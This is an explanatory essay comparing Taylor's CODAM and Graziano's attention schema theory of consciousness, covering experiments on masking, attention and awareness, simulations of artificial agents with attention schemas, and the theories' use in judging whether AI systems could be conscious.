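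Taylor and Fragopanagos noted that participants had trained for up to ten hours, so they might have learned an automatic response to the animals. Alternatively, they might have attended to two places at once. Brain imaging during the task could show whether participants were using the circuits involved in automatic responses. Neither reply is unreasonable, but each raises a problem. An automatic response explains how people gave the right answer, but not how they could have been conscious of the animal, if they were. Attention to two places preserves the link between attention and consciousness but complicates Taylor's explanation of why there is only one self, which depends on a competition in the controller with a single winner. Two simultaneous commands would seem to produce two copies, and he would have to explain why they do not produce two owners.

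They gave a similar reply to experiments on change blindness, the failure to notice a change between two views of a scene. Participants saw eight objects, then a grey screen, then the objects again, and had to say whether a particular one had changed. They were right every time when a cue picked out the object in advance, 90 per cent of the time when the cue came during the grey screen, and 60 per cent when it came with the second view. The 90 per cent result suggests that people briefly retained far more than the four or so objects that working memory can hold well.

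Victor Lamme used such findings to argue that people are conscious of more than they attend to. Taylor and Fragopanagos answered that participants had spread weak attention over all eight objects. In their simulation, the memory of the relevant object declined steadily as the cue came later, until it fell to the background level. This decline matches the pattern in the experiments, though Taylor and Fragopanagos had not yet tried to fit the data quantitatively.

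The simulation supports their answer, but the answer makes CODAM harder to test. If attention can be weak, divided or automatic, almost any conscious experience will involve some of it. But Taylor and Fragopanagos also define attention more strictly, as a signal from the attention controller, so a conscious experience without that signal would refute them.

### What would refute CODAM

Taylor came close to naming such a case in 2007. He asked what people would experience if one of the two peaks occurred without the other, though he was not sure that a P3 could occur alone. His theory suggests these answers:

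| N2 | P3 | What CODAM implies | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | An owner and content | An object that a person sees normally |
| Present | Absent | A copied command, but no awareness of the object | An object hidden by masking |
| Absent | Absent | Neither owner nor content | A second target missed in a deep blink |
| Absent | Present | Content with no owner, which should not occur | None known to Taylor and Fragopanagos |

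The last row offers the best chance of a refutation. If people showed a P3 but no N2 in response to a cup, yet described seeing it normally, the content would have reached them without the signal that is supposed to make it theirs. But this would refute CODAM only if Taylor had said in advance which part of the N2 he meant. When the N2pc was missing, he turned to the wider N2. If that were missing too, a defender could still say the copy was in a part of the brain that scalp electrodes record poorly.

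A P3 is not completely reliable evidence of awareness either. In *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) flashed a target followed by a mask and asked people how visible the target was. People usually saw it when the interval between the two was longer than about 50 milliseconds, and seeing it went with widespread brain activity from about 300 milliseconds onwards. They called this late stage a marker of consciousness, but participants had to report what they saw, so some of the late activity may have come from preparing the report. Schiano Lomoriello and colleagues treat the main part of the P3 as a sign that an item is entering working memory, which is closer to how Taylor uses it.

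The P3 may also be a response to an item other than the target. In a 2015 study that Schiano Lomoriello and colleagues describe, second targets that people missed during the blink were still followed by a P3, but it peaked 100 milliseconds later than the P3 for targets they reported. The participants had probably stored the next item in the stream instead. A P3 without an N2 would therefore refute CODAM only if it was clearly a response to the object the person reported.

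Interfering with the copy would be a better test than looking for it in averaged scalp voltages. For bodily movement, *From Spontaneous Ignitions to Sensorimotor Cell Assemblies via Dopamine* refers to "a wealth of evidence" for corollary discharge, and the monkey experiments described earlier show that researchers can block a copy while leaving the command intact. Extending the idea to attention is reasonable. In *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024) treat directing attention as a covert mental action, which the brain selects in the same way as an eye movement. But this is an assumption of their mathematical framework, not a recording of a copied attention command.

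Suppose researchers found a pathway for the copied attention command and could safely block it in a person. CODAM predicts that the person could still direct attention to the red cup, but more slowly and with more interference from the napkin. If blocking the pathway did not change the person's speed or errors, Taylor would be wrong about what the copy does.

Testing the claim about ownership would be harder, since a person with the cup in working memory might say "I see a cup" out of habit. A memory test could avoid this problem, because in Taylor's account a person can remember an event as their own only if the ownership signal was stored. People whose copy had been blocked should therefore know later that there was a cup on the table but not remember seeing it. If they remembered it as vividly as anyone else, Taylor would have to give up either this account of memory or the idea that the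 copy is the owner.

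## How does CODAM differ from Graziano's attention schema theory?

The Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano published attention schema theory with Sabine Kastner in 2011, about a decade after Taylor introduced CODAM. Both theories borrow ideas from the control of movement, and in both, the brain needs information about its own attention. Taylor thought this information was a copy of the command to move attention, whereas Graziano thinks it is a simplified description of attention, which he calls the attention schema. Graziano thinks people claim to be aware because their brains contain this description.

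The resemblance is not evidence that Taylor influenced Graziano. Graziano does not cite Taylor in *Consciousness Engineered* (2016), *Consciousness and the attention schema* (2020) or *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024). In *Toward a standard model of consciousness* (2019), Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues discuss more than ten related accounts, including one that explains consciousness by internal models used for prediction and control, but CODAM is not among them. Published comparisons of the two theories are also hard to find, so any comparison has to rely on each man's own papers.

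### A machine looks at an apple

Graziano based the attention schema on the body schema, the brain's model of the body. A person with her eyes closed still knows that her arm is raised, because her brain keeps a running description of the arm's shape, joints and position. The description leaves out the muscle attachments and the proteins that make muscles contract. It can also be wrong, as when an amputee feels a phantom limb. The brain uses it mainly to control movement. Engineers have found that a controller works better if it contains a model of what it controls, and Graziano argues that the brain needs a model of attention for the same reason.

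In *Consciousness Engineered*, Graziano imagines building a robot that looks at an apple. With a model of the apple and a language system, the robot can report that the apple is red and round. With a model of itself, it can also describe its body and recall where it grew up. But it cannot answer a question about its mental relationship to the apple, because neither model contains information about that relationship.

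Graziano then adds an attention schema, which describes the robot's attention as something inside it that takes hold of things and lets it react to them. The robot can now say that it has "a mental possession of the apple". If asked what this possession is made of, the robot says that the possession has no physical properties, because the schema contains nothing about circuits or competing signals. A phone playing a recording of "I am aware of the apple" would not be equivalent, because *The Attention Schema Theory* (2017) requires a detailed model beneath the level of language, from which the machine can answer new questions consistently.

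A CODAM robot looking at the same apple would issue a command to attend to it, store a copy of the command, and then admit the apple to working memory. It too could report a red apple. But Taylor's model gives it no obvious way to answer the question about its mental relationship to the apple, because the copy specifies a target but does not describe what attention is. Some other module would have to detect the copy and connect it with a concept of awareness before the robot could talk about being aware.

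By contrast, Graziano's robot could talk fluently about its awareness without storing a copy of any command, and Taylor would then have to say that nobody was having the experience. The theories also differ on the self. Taylor identified the owner of experience with the copy, which he thought had no content. In Graziano's theory, the "I" in "I am aware of the apple" comes from a separate model that can include the body and a life history, and the attention schema supplies only the "am aware of".

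Taylor's copy of the attention command and Graziano's attention schema could both exist in one brain. Graziano says that the arm schema includes predictions of how the brain's commands will move the arm. A similar schema for attention would have to predict the effects of attention commands, and a copy of each command would be a natural input. Finding Taylor's copy would therefore not refute Graziano, who could treat it as one source of information for the schema.

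The theories differ more clearly if attention ever moves without a command. Graziano's schema is supposed to track attention whether the person directed it or a stimulus attracted it. If a bright flash won the competition between visual signals without help from the attention controller, the schema could still register the result and the person could be aware of the flash. In CODAM, there would be no command to copy and therefore no owner of the experience. Taylor avoided this problem by proposing that striking events also activate the controller, but his theory requires that they do so every time.

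### Other people's attention

Graziano also gives the schema a social function. If Bill is attending to a sandwich, he is likely to act on it or remember it, so a model of his attention helps others predict his behaviour. Graziano proposes that people use the same kind of model for themselves and for others, and that in both cases they describe what it represents as awareness. People attribute awareness automatically, which is why a ventriloquist's puppet seems aware even to an audience that knows it isn't.

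He supports this with brain imaging, which shows that judging what other people are aware of activates parts of the temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back and side of the brain. Damage there can leave patients unaware of everything on one side of space. This overlap offers some support, but the region has many other functions, and Graziano calls the region poorly understood.

CODAM has no module for attributing awareness to other people. A brain can copy its own attention commands but has no access to the commands in another person's brain. Taylor could add a separate mechanism for judging where someone else is attending, but the copy of one's own commands would not explain why people use the same concept of awareness for others as for themselves.

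### Attention without awareness

When a hidden cue attracts attention, CODAM implies a moment of ownership that the person cannot report. Graziano's theory avoids this difficulty because it predicts that attention and awareness will sometimes separate. Just as the arm schema can fail to track the arm, the attention schema can fail to track where attention has gone. Attention should then continue, but the brain should control it less well.

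The same flexibility makes Graziano's theory harder to refute. He says that awareness and attention "closely – but not perfectly – covary", without saying how much mismatch would count against the theory. When critics point out that people are aware of objects at the edge of vision, he answers that those objects receive some attention too, much as Taylor and Fragopanagos did. Unlike Taylor, he can also accept a few real exceptions. The prediction about control is therefore the better test.

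Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, reviewed experiments on what awareness changes and found that its clearest link was with the control of attention. Their main example is a 2006 study by Yoshiaki Tsushima and colleagues. Participants picked out two digits from a stream of letters while irrelevant dots moved in the background. Performance dropped sharply when 5 per cent of the dots moved together, too few for people to tell the direction. It recovered at 20 per cent, when the motion was easy to see. The weaker motion was more disruptive, apparently because the brain did not suppress it.

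*Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention* (Webb, Kean and Graziano, 2016) describes three experiments designed to test the theory. In the first, a white spot flashed to the left or right for about 50 milliseconds, and rings then appeared on both sides as a mask. People reported seeing the spot on 30 per cent of trials when the rings followed at once, and on 80 per cent when the rings came 50 milliseconds later. Participants then judged the tilt of a line on one side or the other. Faster answers on the spot's side meant that the spot had attracted attention.

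Webb and colleagues tested 75 people at five delays between 165 and 590 milliseconds after the spot appeared. The spot's effect on attention did not change significantly with the delay when the timing made the spot visible (p = 0.61), but it varied a great deal when the timing hid the spot (p = 0.000005). The difference between the two patterns was also significant (p = 0.02). At 270 milliseconds the hidden spot attracted more attention than the visible one, so awareness was not just stronger attention.

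They concluded that attention "wobbles" without awareness. But they tested each delay on a different group of 15 people, so the wobble is a difference between groups, and the experiment did not follow anyone's attention over time.

The second experiment used 75 new participants and dropped the question about whether they had seen the spot, which made the spot irrelevant. Attention normally moves away from an irrelevant location after a short time. At 485 milliseconds, it had moved away from visible spots but not from hidden ones (p = 0.03). In the third experiment, 26 people looked for a target that appeared 50 milliseconds after a barely visible dot. The dot's contrast affected attention more when they were sure they had not seen the dot (p = 0.03).

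All three results matched predictions that Webb and colleagues had derived from control theory, though they said this did not prove the theory. They also considered a simpler explanation, that people who see a stimulus can decide how much attention to give it. They thought this unlikely, because turning away from an irrelevant location is automatic and 50 milliseconds is too short for a decision. The second reason is weaker, because the target in the third experiment stayed on the screen for up to a second, which left time for slower processes to affect the answer.

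Another difficulty is that a later mask gives the brain longer to process the spot. The reversal at 270 milliseconds rules out the idea that a stronger signal simply attracts more attention. But Thorat and Chopra point out that a stronger signal might both start a control process and produce awareness, without the awareness contributing to control.

### Learning where to look

In *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness*, Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues (2020) separated awareness of a cue from awareness of what the cue predicts. A red ring appeared for 35 milliseconds in one of ten places, and a tilted line followed half a second after the ring's onset. The line appeared to one particular side of the ring in 70 per cent of trials, to the other side in 15 per cent, and at the ring's location in 15 per cent.

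In the first experiment, 28 people were told about this pattern. They answered about 7 milliseconds faster at the ring's location than beside it, which showed that the ring attracted attention automatically. They were also about 9 milliseconds faster on the likely side than on the unlikely side, so they had shifted their attention to where the line would probably be. In the second experiment, 25 people were not told about the pattern, and none of them noticed it. Both effects remained, at about 14 and 10 milliseconds.

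When Wilterson and colleagues hid the ring itself, it still attracted attention, but people were worse at shifting their attention to the likely side. The researchers had predicted both results. To move attention a little to the right of the ring, the brain needs a record that attention is on the ring, but the person doesn't have to be conscious of the rule that makes the move useful. In two further experiments, people who had learned such a shift in some places also made it in neighbouring places where they had not practised. This fits a general model of attention better than a list of separate habits.

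The effects are small, but together they are more specific than a general finding that people do better when they can see the cue. They are also slightly hard for CODAM to explain. In Taylor and Fragopanagos's simulation of masking, a hidden object produced almost the same copied command as a visible one. If the copy is what makes attention accurate, hiding the ring should not reduce accuracy much.

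Taylor could answer that CODAM also corrects attention by comparing the goal with working memory, which a hidden ring never enters. That would explain the impairment without an attention schema. A better test would measure the copied command directly while the ring was hidden. If the command and its copy were normal but attention still failed to shift, the copy would not be enough to control attention in this way.

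### Artificial agents with a schema

Simulations can test whether a model of attention is useful, since researchers can add or remove it. Andrew Wilterson and Graziano reported in 2021 that agents tracking and catching a ball in a noisy environment needed an attention schema. Piefke and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, found that agents given an additional resource can develop a schema in it through learning, so programmers do not have to build one in. The learned schema held only partial information about where attention was, which fits Graziano's long-held view that the schema is simplified.

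Other simulations concern the attention schema's social function. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) trained groups of agents by reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. Agents that used a schema as a recurrent internal control, one that feeds back on itself over time, performed best, though Liu and colleagues called the results preliminary.

*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (Farrell, Ziman and Graziano, 2024) used transformers, the type of network behind current language models. An agent with an attention schema was better at classifying what other agents were attending to, and they could classify its attention more easily. Pairs of agents also did better at painting a scene together, which required each to predict the other. The improvement was specific to such tasks, so a larger network alone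 does not explain it. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) uses an attention schema to manage attention inside transformers.

These simulations show that a model of attention can be useful, but not that it makes anyone aware. Thorat and Chopra make the same point about the ball-tracking agents. The simulations also don't show whether a copied command would work as well. In a simple environment where attention goes exactly where the controller sends it, an agent could work out its current attention from its past commands. The schema should have an advantage when noise or distracters move attention unexpectedly. Comparing agents that have only the copied commands with agents that have a separate description of their attention would show how large that advantage is.

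### Saying that one is conscious

The main criticism of the attention schema theory is that it explains why people say they are conscious but not why they are conscious. Graziano accepts this description, and wrote in 2017 that the theory explains how a machine claims to have a subjective experience but "emphatically does not explain how we have a subjective experience". He thinks the demand for such an explanation is based on a mistake.

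He defended this in *Consciousness and the attention schema*, a reply to critics who included Richard Brown, Joseph LeDoux and David Rosenthal. He argues that nobody can describe the pattern of blood flow in their own brain by introspection, because the brain has no model of it that thought and speech can use. So the presence of something in the brain is never enough to explain why a person reports it. Even if people have a real, inner consciousness, they can report it only because their brains contain information describing it. Models in the brain are always simplified, so the consciousness people think they have must differ from what they really have, which according to Graziano is attention.

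Graziano's argument about reports is persuasive, because a theory of consciousness needs to explain how the relevant information gets into the brain's language system, and CODAM does not. But an incomplete description can still describe something that is felt. For example, a person may be wrong about much of her pain and still be in pain. Graziano needs a further argument to show that the description does not describe a real feeling.

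In *Illusionism Big and Small*, Graziano asks his readers to imagine two arrows. Arrow A goes from neurons to a conscious feeling, and most theories try to explain it. Arrow B goes from the feeling back to the neurons, so that the person can think and talk about the feeling. He argues that Arrow B would require neurons with a special receptor for feelings, which nobody has found. He concludes that only two kinds of theory are left, "magic and illusionism".

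This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that the brain produces feelings as something extra, but much less of a problem for Taylor's claim that the copied command *is* the sense of ownership. A copied command is a neural signal, so other neurons can respond to it without any special receptor. Taylor's claim belongs to neither of Graziano's two groups. It would fall into the first only under Taylor's looser wording, in which the copy "created" consciousness. Taylor still lacks an account of how the copy leads to the words "I am aware", and a reason to believe that the copy is the sense of ownership.

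In 2016 Graziano said he balked at the word "illusion" because most people take an illusion to be something that does not exist. He preferred to call consciousness a caricature of attention. By 2024 he described his theory as overtly illusionist, though he still thought "caricature" might be the better word.

One can also accept Graziano's aim but doubt that he has achieved it. Thorat and Chopra, following David Chalmers and François Kammerer, argue that an incomplete model does not explain why experience seems so strongly to be more than a physical process. The body schema, for example, leaves out muscle proteins, yet people do not conclude that their arms are non-physical. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, partly answer this by arguing that attention is invisible and has no sharp edges or exact location, so a model of it will describe something vague. But something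 can seem vague without seeming impossible to explain. Thorat and Chopra add that the theory does not yet explain why a pain hurts. CODAM does not explain this either.

### Use in assessing AI systems

Graziano's theory has influenced discussions of machine consciousness more than Taylor's has. In *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, Blum and Blum (2024) present a formal design for a conscious machine that builds models of its inner and outer worlds, and write that these models "align closely" with the attention schema theory. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew on the theory for their list of indicators of consciousness in AI, published in 2023 and again in 2025. The 2023 indicator based on the theory is a predictive model that represents the current state of attention and helps control it. None of the fourteen indicators on that list comes from CODAM.

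A robot built to Taylor's design might still meet this indicator. CODAM's forward module uses the copied command to predict what attention will select, and the monitor uses it to correct mistakes. If using a copied command counts as representing attention, robots built to either theory meet the indicator, so it can't be used to tell the theories apart. If the system must also contain a description of what attention is and does, only Graziano's robot qualifies.

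On both theories, a chatbot's statement that it is conscious is not good evidence that it is, because a language model can learn such sentences from human writing. On Graziano's theory, investigators would have to look inside the chatbot for a model of its own attention that produces the statement. On Taylor's, they would look for a stored copy of an attention command, which would have to be in the physical circuits because he did not think software could be conscious.
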